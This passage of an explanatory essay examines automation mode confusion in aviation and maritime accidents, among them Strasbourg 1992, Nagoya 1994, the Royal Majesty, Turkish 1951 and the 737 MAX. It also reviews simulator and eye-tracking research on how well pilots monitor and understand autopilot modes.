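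A separate button, some distance from the knob, switched between the modes. It also changed how the aircraft steered, because Airbus had paired vertical speed with heading and path angle with ground track. The captain had been using heading mode to follow the controller's turns, so he would have been in vertical speed mode unless he pressed the button. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) noted that a pilot could start a descent by turning and pulling the knob in one continuous movement. A pilot in a hurry could easily skip the button.

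This crew had prepared for a different approach and changed plans late to avoid a delay. The controller's guidance then put them left of the approach course. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. They concentrated on lining up with the runway and almost stopped checking the descent.

Several displays could have alerted them. The annunciator named the active mode and put a box around it for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost directly at the label to read it. Airbus taught pilots to check other targets on the main display, but that display did not repeat the selected descent value. The flight director was misleading because its centered bars looked like confirmation that all was well, when they showed only that the aircraft was following its instructions exactly.

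The vertical speed indicator should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. Twelve seconds later, the captain extended the airbrakes, so he had apparently noticed the speed increasing, but neither pilot questioned why. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system because Air Inter had decided against fitting one after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms.

The commission that investigated the Strasbourg accident, often used as the standard example of mode confusion, could not establish the reason for the descent rate "with any degree of certainty" (*Direct Causes of the Accident*, 1993). It thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode or dialed in the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the panel had malfunctioned. The aircraft was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode, according to *Facts Established by the Investigation*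 (1993). The captain may have forgotten to press the button or pressed it badly. Or he may have known the mode and dialed in "33" because he had just said "3.3" in the briefing, which would be a slip of the hand rather than mode confusion.

Later accounts left out some of this caution. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites an FAA-funded website that presented the crew's false belief about the mode as the accident report's finding. The commission did have some evidence from other crews, since A320 pilots often made this type of error in training and a few cases in service had become dangerous. Its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for an unambiguous display whatever the cause had been, and the window now shows "-3300".

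### Fighting the autopilot: Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying by hand toward the runway at Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go levers on the throttles, which engage go-around mode, used to climb away from an abandoned landing. Thrust increased and the aircraft leveled off. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode and descend back to the glide path.

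The first officer pushed the control wheel forward. The crew also engaged the autopilots, which came on in go-around mode and commanded a climb.

The control wheel moves the elevator, but the autopilot could also tilt the horizontal stabilizer, to which the elevator is attached. The A300's stabilizer has about three times the elevator's area. As the first officer held the elevator nose-down, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer nose-up to get the aircraft back to its climb. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes the stabilizer moving from 5.3 degrees to its limit of about 12.3. For a while the effects of the two surfaces roughly canceled out, so the aircraft kept descending and the crew could not tell from its path that anything was wrong.

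At about 700 feet, the crew disengaged the autopilot, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. The aircraft had slowed enough to trigger automatic stall protection, which added thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the extra thrust also pushed the nose up. The captain took over, could not hold the nose down, and tried to go around, which added more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, the aircraft stalled at about 1,700 feet, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

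Unlike the Asiana pilots, this crew knew which mode had come on, but they did not know how to get out of it or what would happen if they resisted it. Selecting land mode, the obvious choice for a crew trying to land, did not cancel go-around mode unless they selected some other mode first. In most modes, pushing the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot, but Airbus had made an exception for land and go-around modes. A pilot who expected a firm push to give back control would have been right in nearly every other part of a flight.

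The crew also had little chance of noticing what the stabilizer was doing. The indicators and trim wheels that showed its position were beside the throttles, outside the pilots' forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. The audible warning of stabilizer movement was inhibited while the autopilot was engaged. The first officer tried the trim switch on his control wheel to reduce the force he was holding, but the autopilot had disabled the switch.

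*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, listed 12 factors in the accident without ranking them. They included the crew's poor coordination and insufficient understanding of the system, the placement of the go levers, unclear manuals, and the lack of any direct warning about the stabilizer.

The last two factors concerned an existing fix. Crews had fought the A300's autopilot in 1985 and again at Helsinki in 1989, and in June 1993 Airbus had offered airlines a modification that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended," and China Airlines decided to wait until the aircraft's computers needed other maintenance. After the crash, the French authorities gave airlines 24 months to install it, and the FAA gave US operators 60 days.

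### One bad altimeter: Amsterdam, 2009

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed just short of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on February 25, 2009, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) traced the accident to the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The altimeter read -8 feet while the aircraft was still far above the runway.

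The autothrottle used that altimeter, so it went into "retard flare" mode, which cuts the engines to idle for touchdown and normally becomes active only below 27 feet. The crew had engaged the right-hand autopilot, which used the working right altimeter and kept following the glideslope. With the engines at idle, the autopilot could hold that path only by raising the nose and losing speed.

At first the idle thrust looked normal, because a crew that needs to descend and slow down expects the throttles to move back. The crew had joined the approach late and above the glideslope, so they had selected a descent of 1,400 feet a minute to catch it. A preliminary report published by the UK Flight Safety Committee (2009) put the speed at about 160 knots as that descent began, against a final approach speed of 144. FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered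 thrust cut* reported the Board's conclusion that the maneuver "obscured" the mode change.

The annunciator showed RETARD, which 737 pilots also see during ordinary idle descents. In a human factors report for the investigation, safety researcher Sidney Dekker noted that no autothrottle indication in the cockpit was unique to retard flare. The crew knew that the left altimeter was malfunctioning. But according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they could not have known that the autothrottle was using it, and neither their manuals nor their training explained what a faulty altimeter might do. AeroSafety World (2010) reported that the first autopilot had also disconnected when the crew tried to engage the second, as the airline had trained them to do.

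The speed kept falling until the stall warning went off at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which seems to have interrupted the first officer, and the still-engaged autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the captain applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled.

As on Asiana 214, the crew assumed that the autothrottle was holding the speed when nothing was. But knowing the autothrottle's modes thoroughly would have helped the Turkish crew less, because the mode change resulted from a false height reading and a wiring choice that their manuals did not mention. They could still have read the airspeed. The Board also criticized them for continuing an approach that was not stable at 1,000 feet. Other crews had encountered the same false reading twice in this aircraft's previous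 eight flights and landed safely.

### Thirty-four hours without GPS: the Royal Majesty, 1995

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had a day and a half to notice their problem, compared with a minute or two for these aircraft crews.

The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by those estimates for the rest of the voyage while the ship drifted west. It ran aground on a shoal off Nantucket on the evening of June 10, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

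The receiver signaled the change with a brief series of chirps, then showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on its screen. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognize that status, but it did compare the GPS position with a dead-reckoned one and sound an alarm if they differed. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

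The officers believed that the ship was following GPS. They plotted its position regularly, but took each position from the same receiver. A second, independent radio navigation system on the bridge would have shown the error if they had compared the two. As the ship neared land, the chief officer saw a radar contact about where he expected a buoy and assumed it was the right one. The second officer couldn't find the next buoy but told the captain that he had seen it.

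The NTSB, which also investigates marine accidents, blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Workload and time pressure, which can explain much of what happened at Strasbourg, explain little here, since successive watches had hours to read two letters on a screen.

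### A function the pilots had not heard of: the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on each one a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by tilting the stabilizer nose-down. MCAS could operate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle-of-attack reading, which came from a single sensor, was high. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.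 Boeing had left MCAS out of its pilot manuals and training.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The captain of that flight stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how he noticed the trim running nose-down by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

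The next crew did not use the cutout switches. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high from the start. The captain's control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the left airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with those on the right. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

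By the time of the second crash, the FAA had told airlines about the hazard and ordered a revised procedure based on the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was already tilted nose-down, and at that speed the force of the air made the hand wheel very hard to turn. The recorder showed electric trim working again about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had switched it back on to raise the nose. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

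"Automation surprise" describes the Lion Air case better than "mode confusion" does. The pilots did not misread a mode, because no label for MCAS existed. They arguably misunderstood manual flight, since they believed the stabilizer would not behave in this way while they were flying by hand. But calling that mode confusion would extend the term to any ignorance of how an aircraft works, and it would no longer identify a particular problem.

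The Ethiopian flight differs even more from the usual cases. Its crew had apparently understood enough to use the right switches but still could not recover. Better mode awareness would have helped only if it had come before the trim and speed built up.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately recognize an unwanted MCAS activation. When it tested one in a simulator, it simulated the stabilizer movement but not the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a bad sensor would also produce. It rated the hazard "major," two steps below "catastrophic." The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

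The two final reports differed in how much they said about the pilots. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, including Boeing's assumptions, the single sensor, the missing information and a badly calibrated replacement part. Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS and described its effects as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but objected that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

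### "Strong, silent, and wrong"

In 2024, Dekker and David Woods, one of the researchers who developed the idea of mode awareness, used the MAX to argue that these accidents have a common structure. They call the automation in them "strong, silent, and wrong." It is strong if designers have given it the authority to act on its own, silent if the crew gets little feedback about what it is doing, and wrong if its model of the world doesn't match reality. MCAS did what its rules required for an aircraft with its nose too high, but the nose was not too high. They borrow the term "literal-minded" for such machines from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about them in 1950.

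A fourth property is that the automation is difficult to direct. On the MAX, MCAS could move the stabilizer faster than the pilots' switches could move it back. Using the switches interrupted MCAS, which is how the Lion Air crew survived more than 20 activations, but only for five seconds at a time. To stop it for good, pilots had to turn off electric trim, which was also their best means of undoing what MCAS had already done.

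Dekker and Woods think the automation's model of the world is bound to differ from the actual world at some point. They want manufacturers to treat this mismatch as a top-level hazard in every high-authority system, and to design the means of supervising and redirecting the system along with the system itself.

One objection is that these were ordinary design faults that engineers could fix without a general theory of automation. A second sensor would have caught the bad reading on the MAX, and Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once for each high reading. Adding two digits to a display window removed the ambiguity at Strasbourg, and the modification that China Airlines had postponed dealt with the override at Nagoya.

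This reply is right about the repairs but doesn't explain why they came so late. Airbus had designed the Nagoya fix ten months before the crash. On the MAX, the usual checks did not flag reliance on a single sensor as a fault. Rose (2024) quotes the Lion Air final report as saying that a single sensor was "deemed appropriate and met all certification requirements." Rose argues that most analyses identify Boeing's bad assumptions without examining why the standard safety assessment methods let them through. Fixes can also add complexity. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, emphasize that Boeing built both the original and the corrected MCAS from layers of separate rules, with more conditions in the corrected version.

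Skraaning and Jamieson, who study how people work with automation in nuclear control rooms, largely agree with Dekker and Woods about what happened on the MAX, but doubt that phrases like "strong and silent" can be turned into experiments. They write that this literature is delightful at first but soon leaves the reader unsatisfied. They would rather sort accidents by the mechanism of failure and reproduce each mechanism in a simulator. They group Asiana 214 with Turkish 1951 because in both cases the automation worked as intended in conditions it was not designed for, and entered modes the crew did not expect. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface shows the crew, whether the automation has failed or is performing as designed.

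The slogan fits some of these accidents better than others. It describes the MAX and Turkish 1951 closely, and the *Royal Majesty* fairly well. At Nagoya the automation was strong, and silent about the stabilizer, but it had accurate information. The problem was that the pilots could not easily redirect it. Strasbourg hardly fits if the commission's preferred explanation is right, because the autopilot flew the descent rate the captain had selected and the panel displayed that rate, though poorly. A general warning about powerful automation would not have led anyone to add two zeros to the displayed descent rate.

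| Case | Mechanism | What the crew probably believed | What they could see | Mode confusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, 1992 | A number meant as an angle, flown as a descent rate | The aircraft was descending at 3.3 degrees | "-33" and a small mode label | Probably, but never proved |
| Nagoya, 1994 | An accidental mode, then opposing commands from pilot and autopilot | Pushing the wheel would bring the aircraft back down to the glide path | The mode's name; stabilizer position outside their forward view | Yes, about how the mode behaved |
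| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | A silent fallback after a cable failed | The ship was following GPS | "DR" and "SOL" in small letters | Yes, for about 34 hours |
| Turkish 1951, 2009 | One bad sensor put the autothrottle in a landing mode | The autothrottle would hold the approach speed | RETARD, a label with more than one meaning | Yes, but set off by a fault |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One bad sensor triggered a function missing from the manuals | Lion Air: unclear; Ethiopian: a trim problem that the cutout switches would stop | Moving trim wheels and several conflicting alerts, but no label for MCAS | Not in the usual sense |

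## What do experiments show about what pilots know and notice?

Accident investigators usually have to infer what a crew believed about the automation. At Strasbourg, they could not establish whether the captain had the wrong mode in mind or had dialed in the wrong number. In a simulator, researchers know which mode is active, and they can ask the pilot about it, change it without warning and record where the pilot looks. Their experiments suggest that experienced pilots often cannot predict what the automation will do in uncommon situations, and that a pilot can look at a mode label without taking in what it means.

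### Twenty pilots on a Boeing 737

For the experiment in their 1993 report, Sarter and Woods designed a flight that would force every participant to deal with known problems in using the flight management system. They had identified these problems by surveying pilots about the system and watching others learn to use it.

Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 for about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits in service, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures and wrote down what the pilot did. When the workload was low, the researchers asked the pilot questions, such as which mode labels the pilot expected to see during the next level-off.

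Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, building a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. But more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, most of which involved rare events or predictions about the automation.

One of these was an aborted takeoff. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the throttles back, selecting reverse thrust and braking by hand, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle.

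On this aircraft, the autothrottle starts the takeoff in a mode labeled N1, after the engine speed it uses as its target. In this mode, it moves the thrust levers to takeoff thrust and keeps them there. At 64 knots it switches automatically to a mode labeled THR HOLD, in which the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them. If a pilot abandons the takeoff at 70 knots and pulls the levers back to idle, they stay there. But if the pilot does this at 40 knots and then lets go, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again toward takeoff thrust.

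Most of the pilots in the experiment did not expect the autothrottle to move the levers, although it would have. The pilot on Asiana 214 made the opposite mistake. He expected the autothrottle to move the levers again after he let go, but it did not.

When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three of the 16 realized they had left it out. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge," meaning facts that people can recite but do not use when a situation calls for them. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. One of the four who had answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

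The pilots described an aborted takeoff rather than performing one, so the result may overstate the danger. A pilot whose hand stayed on the levers would presumably feel them move. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the mode would think to hold the levers back, but did not test this.

Other answers revealed similar gaps:

- Five of the 20 pilots predicted that both N1 and THR HOLD would appear during the takeoff. Twelve named only one of the labels, and three named neither.
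- Five knew the height at which go-around mode becomes available during a descent.
- Seven knew no way to leave approach mode once the aircraft was following the runway's radio beams. Another seven mixed methods that work with methods that do not, such as pressing the approach button again.

The last of these matters if a controller suddenly tells a crew to turn or climb to avoid another aircraft. The crew at Nagoya had a similar problem, since they knew which mode was active but not how to get out of it.

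Late in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at its current rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. On a normal approach, an aircraft takes about four minutes to descend from 3,000 feet to the runway. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to signal a failure.

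Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. None of the trainees knew what the aircraft would do if a pilot selected an excessive climb rate in vertical speed mode, while nine of the experienced pilots did. But on most tasks the two groups performed about equally.

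According to Sarter and Woods, the gaps persisted despite experience flying the aircraft because pilots become skilled at a few methods and stick to them, so they rarely enter the situations that would expose what they do not know. They also argued that when something odd does happen, the displays give pilots little help in working out why. In earlier surveys, pilots had seemed more confident about the system than these results justified. One participant said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this."

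### A more independent aircraft

After studying the 737-300, an early glass-cockpit design, Sarter and Woods turned to the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority to act without the pilot and more interaction among its parts. They collected accounts of automation surprises from A320 pilots and then ran a simulator study of complete flights. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) describes the simulator study.

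Pilots of the newer aircraft still made mode errors and experienced automation surprises. But the more independent system gave them more opportunities to step in too late, or not at all, when it did something undesirable. This fits the two researchers' earlier argument that mode errors include failures to act.

### Can pilots explain a surprise afterward?

The early experiments involved small groups, mostly in the first decade or so of glass cockpits. Pilots who grew up with automation might understand it better. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017), in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested a larger and more recent group. They gave 202 airline pilots short written accounts of events in which automation that was working properly had done something unexpected, and asked them to list as many possible causes as they could. 178 of the questionnaires were usable.

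The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable. Every pilot answered the takeoff question, and half answered each of the other questions.

| Event | What was probably happening | All explanations acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the runway's radio beam instead of turning onto it | The autopilot limits how steeply it banks, so it needs room to turn | 83% |
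| The pilot selected a lower altitude just as the aircraft began to level off, and it kept climbing | Altitude capture was already active and did not respond to the new target | 49% |
| The pilot selected a turn right after takeoff, and the aircraft went straight ahead | The autopilot holds the runway track until it reaches a certain height | 48% |
| The pilot entered a new runway, and the aircraft stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
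| The aircraft missed altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | It could not meet them from its position, height and speed | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots, not percentages.

Mauro and colleagues concluded that pilots' understanding fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots could reason about the missed turn because a human flying by hand would face the same problem. Altitude capture and the takeoff rule have no equivalent in hand flying, so pilots had to remember how the system works. The last two events depended on data and calculations that the flight management computer mostly does not display.

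With only five events, it is hard to be sure that complexity made the difference. The question about the programmed descent also gave pilots little information. They read that the pilot had programmed the descent properly and that the aircraft had missed the restrictions, and they had to explain why. The researchers counted blank answers as wrong and told pilots to answer even if an event did not apply to their current aircraft.

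Neither rank, flight hours, time in automated aircraft nor source of training predicted how well a pilot did, even though the captains averaged about 10,900 flight hours and the first officers about 2,400. Fewer than 5% of the pilots said they knew only a little about automation. Pilots who considered the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations, but they may have found it predictable because they understood it.

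This is consistent with the benefits of experience found in the 1993 study. Pilots who forget to engage a mode find out within minutes, because the aircraft does not do what they wanted, but pilots who misunderstand why an aircraft missed an altitude restriction may never learn the real reason.

### Do pilots notice a mode change?

Knowing what a mode does helps only if the pilot also knows that it is active. Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested this with an error much like the one at Strasbourg. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches in flight path angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the aircraft to vertical speed mode, and it began to descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off its path. Rosenkrans describes what appears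 to be the same experiment, but dates the report to 1995 and gives the number as 11 of 12. He adds that the labels had shown the mode changes normally.

Eye-tracking cameras can help show why. Sarter (2024) reviewed 20 eye-tracking studies for the FAA in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*. Five of them had collected data on how pilots monitor automation. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and the psychologist Christopher Wickens published the most revealing of these five in 2007.

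Mumaw (2000), then at Boeing, described the design of an experiment in *What's it doing now?*. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter sat in the other seat. The flight included changes of runway, altitude and speed that required pilots to manage the modes actively. Afterward, the pilots took a test of their knowledge of the automation.

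The researchers also falsified the mode labels three times. They changed the pitch label once in the climb and once in the descent, and the autothrottle label later in the descent. Each false label named a mode that would not normally appear at that point, but the aircraft's behavior did not change.

Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each of the three false labels, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and that pilot caught only one of them.

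Over the whole flight, the pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight display and 25% looking at the navigation display. The mode labels, which are part of the main display, got only 2.5%. A typical glance at them lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 for other parts of the display. That is about 90 seconds per hour, or one glance every 16 seconds on average. So the pilots did check the labels, but they spent much more time looking at what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude, than at which modes were making it do so.

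This is a reasonable way to fly most of the time, because speed and altitude are what ultimately matter. But they show a mode's effect only after that effect has begun. On Asiana 214, for example, the airspeed looked normal for 42 seconds after the autothrottle went into HOLD.

The false labels are an imperfect test because ignoring one did no harm. Everything else on the display showed a normal flight, and a pilot might reasonably have given that more weight than one odd abbreviation. But most pilots also failed to act in time on a genuine label that did affect the flight. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report that a change of cruising altitude put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it will not start its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16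 looked at the label and did nothing, and many of those who missed the descent were surprised when it did not begin.

### The 30 to 40 percent figure

In a 2004 paper that Rosenkrans quotes, Daniel Boorman and Mumaw wrote that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes on the annunciator, even though a green box briefly surrounds each new label. They attributed the figure, which is widely repeated, to "Boeing research," but the quoted passage does not describe the method.

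Björklund and colleagues found a similar number in 2006. According to Sarter's summary of their study, 12 professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with modern 737 displays while the researchers tracked the eyes of both pilots in each crew. They recorded 418 mode changes over 12 flights of about an hour, or about one every 100 seconds. Pilots looked at the mode label within ten seconds in 47% of cases, took between ten and 20 seconds in another 13%, and never checked it in the remaining 40%.

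The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because one counts changes that pilots did not detect and the other counts changes that they did not look at. Counting looks can make pilots seem more aware than they are, since the 747-400 pilots looked at false labels without noticing that they were false. It can also make pilots seem less aware than they are, since a pilot may hear the other pilot announce a mode, glimpse the change without looking directly at it, or work it out from the movement of the throttles. Neither figure is a rate of mode confusion, because a pilot who fails to check a label that reads as expected is still right about the mode.

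Dill and Young found more frequent monitoring when they followed ten airline crews through simulated approaches at NASA in 2015. At least one pilot was looking at the mode labels for about 12% of the flight. The pilot monitoring glanced at them every 4.1 seconds on average, and the pilot flying every 9.5. But modes matter more and change more often during approaches than in cruise. The averages also don't show whether a pilot looked at the right moment. Someone could check the labels hundreds of times during a flight and still miss the ten seconds in which a box surrounds a new label.

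### Why looking is not understanding

To respond correctly to a mode label, a pilot must look at it, read it, know what the mode does, work out what the aircraft will do next, and act. Mumaw and Billman point out that an eye tracker records only the first step. It can't show whether the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT failed to register the word ALT, or read it correctly but didn't know that the aircraft would stay at its cruising altitude.

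People can overlook what they do not expect to see. In a 1999 experiment, Simons and Chabris asked people to follow part of the action in a video, and almost half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman suggest that pilots can miss an unexpected value in the same way, such as when they check whether the flaps are set for takeoff. They cite the Spanair Flight 5022 accident as an example.

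A small study by Diez and colleagues in 2001 suggests that pilots often take in only part of a mode label. The researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during each simulated flight and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and position well. They could say whether some mode was engaged, but often could not say which one, especially for thrust and pitch. They had looked 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they later remembered, which is a large difference because a typical glance at the labels lasts 0.4 seconds.

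Expectation also affects where pilots look in the first place. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, explains a common model of this, called SEEV after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. One version estimates the chance that a person will look at a display as

P(look) = s × salience − f × effort + k × (expectancy × value)

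Here s, f and k are weights. Salience is how strongly the display attracts attention, and effort is the cost of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks the display is to have new information, and value is how useful that information would be.

The last term is a product, so a very important label still gets little attention from a pilot who does not expect it to change. This is a problem for indirect mode changes. If the pilot has no reason to expect one, only the label's salience can attract the pilot's eye, which in practice means the box that appears around the label for ten seconds.

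Björklund and colleagues found no significant difference between how often pilots checked the mode label after choosing a mode themselves and how often they checked after the system changed it. If the explanation above were complete, they should have checked more often after their own choices. Perhaps pilots who have just pressed a button see little value in checking because they feel sure of what the label will read. Many automatic changes, such as an ordinary level-off, are also predictable.

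*Visual INTeraction and Human Effectiveness in the Cockpit, II* (Zon, Neary and colleagues, 2003) links what pilots notice to what they know. In older cockpits, pilots learned a fixed pattern for scanning the dials. With glass displays, they have to ask themselves specific questions to know what to look for, so their scanning depends more on their mental model. A pilot with a faulty belief about the automation can therefore fail to look for the evidence that would correct it, as seems to have happened on Asiana 214.

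### Why two pilots can miss the same thing

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. How well this works depends on whether they look at different things.

Jarvis tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews from two large UK airlines during busy simulated arrivals into London Heathrow. He analyzed 375 seconds of each flight. When steering by hand, the pilot flying spent 213 of those seconds looking at the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking. With the autopilot on, the time fell to 48 seconds.

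The pilot monitoring also spent less time on the attitude display, 40 seconds instead of 59, and so did not make up for the other pilot's drop. The crew's combined time on it fell by about two-thirds, from 271 seconds to 88. Both pilots shifted their attention to the navigation display and spent about 50 seconds each on it.

Jarvis argues that accident investigators may be describing this duplication when they blame a crew for "inadequate" monitoring. He also objects that they usually have no record of where the pilots looked. They infer poor monitoring from the fact that the crew missed something, which assumes that adequate monitoring was possible.

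His analysis covers the attitude and navigation displays, not the mode labels, but the same question applies to the labels. In the study by Björklund and colleagues, the pilot flying checked 56% of mode changes and the pilot monitoring checked 65%. If the two pilots' misses were independent, both would have missed about 15% of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). If they tended to miss the same changes, the figure could have been as high as 35%.

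Some overlap seems likely because two pilots at the same airline have usually had similar training, so they may have the same gaps in their knowledge. They also become busy at the same moments, as the Asiana pilots did when HOLD appeared.

### Is monitoring an impossible task?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt that pilots could improve on these results simply by trying harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about factories and power plants but drew some examples from aircraft.

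Experiments going back to the 1940s had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone must notice if the alarm fails, and an operator is unlikely to watch an alarm that has worked for years. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

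Bainbridge's other argument would hold even for an operator who never got tired. Engineers install an automatic system because it can do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer uses more factors than a person can, and works faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Where engineers chose the computer because human judgment was not good enough, Bainbridge wrote, the person monitoring it has "an impossible task." She thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

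Researchers at NASA dispute how well the first argument fits pilots. In *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) told a pilots' union that monitoring differs from vigilance, since pilots rarely stare at a single source but look around for information and try to make sense of it. Feary and colleagues also thought that interruptions, workload, fatigue and wandering thoughts prevent pilots from staying completely aware throughout their time on duty.

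The accidents support both sides to some extent. The *Royal Majesty* drifted off course over a day and a half in which little seemed to happen, much as Bainbridge's argument about attention would predict. The Asiana crew missed HOLD during one of the busiest minutes of their flight, so boredom cannot explain it. Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions applies more directly to the programmed descent in the 2017 questionnaire. A pilot can see that an aircraft has missed an altitude restriction, but cannot follow the computer's calculations closely enough to predict the miss.

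### How far the results reach

The samples were small. If the 20 pilots in the 1993 study had been a random sample, their answers about the aborted takeoff would be consistent with anywhere from about 58% to 92% of pilots leaving out the autothrottle. But they were volunteers from a single airline, and less confident pilots may have stayed away, so the true figure could be higher.

The researchers also chose tasks they expected to cause trouble. This is a sensible way to find gaps in people's knowledge, but the results are not error rates for ordinary flights. Pilots hardly ever abort a takeoff at 40 knots, and the 1993 participants did the routine tasks well. Researchers have used surveys and incident reports to try to estimate how often mode confusion occurs in service.

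Many of the questions tested recall more than performance. Pilots may handle an aircraft correctly without being able to name the next label, just as drivers can change gear without knowing how to describe a clutch. Pilots can also know something but fail to apply it, as those with inert knowledge showed. The VNAV ALT result is stronger evidence of performance because the pilots had to act, and 16 of the 20 did not act in time. But an experimenter occupied the other seat, so the study could not show how often a second airline pilot would have caught the problem.

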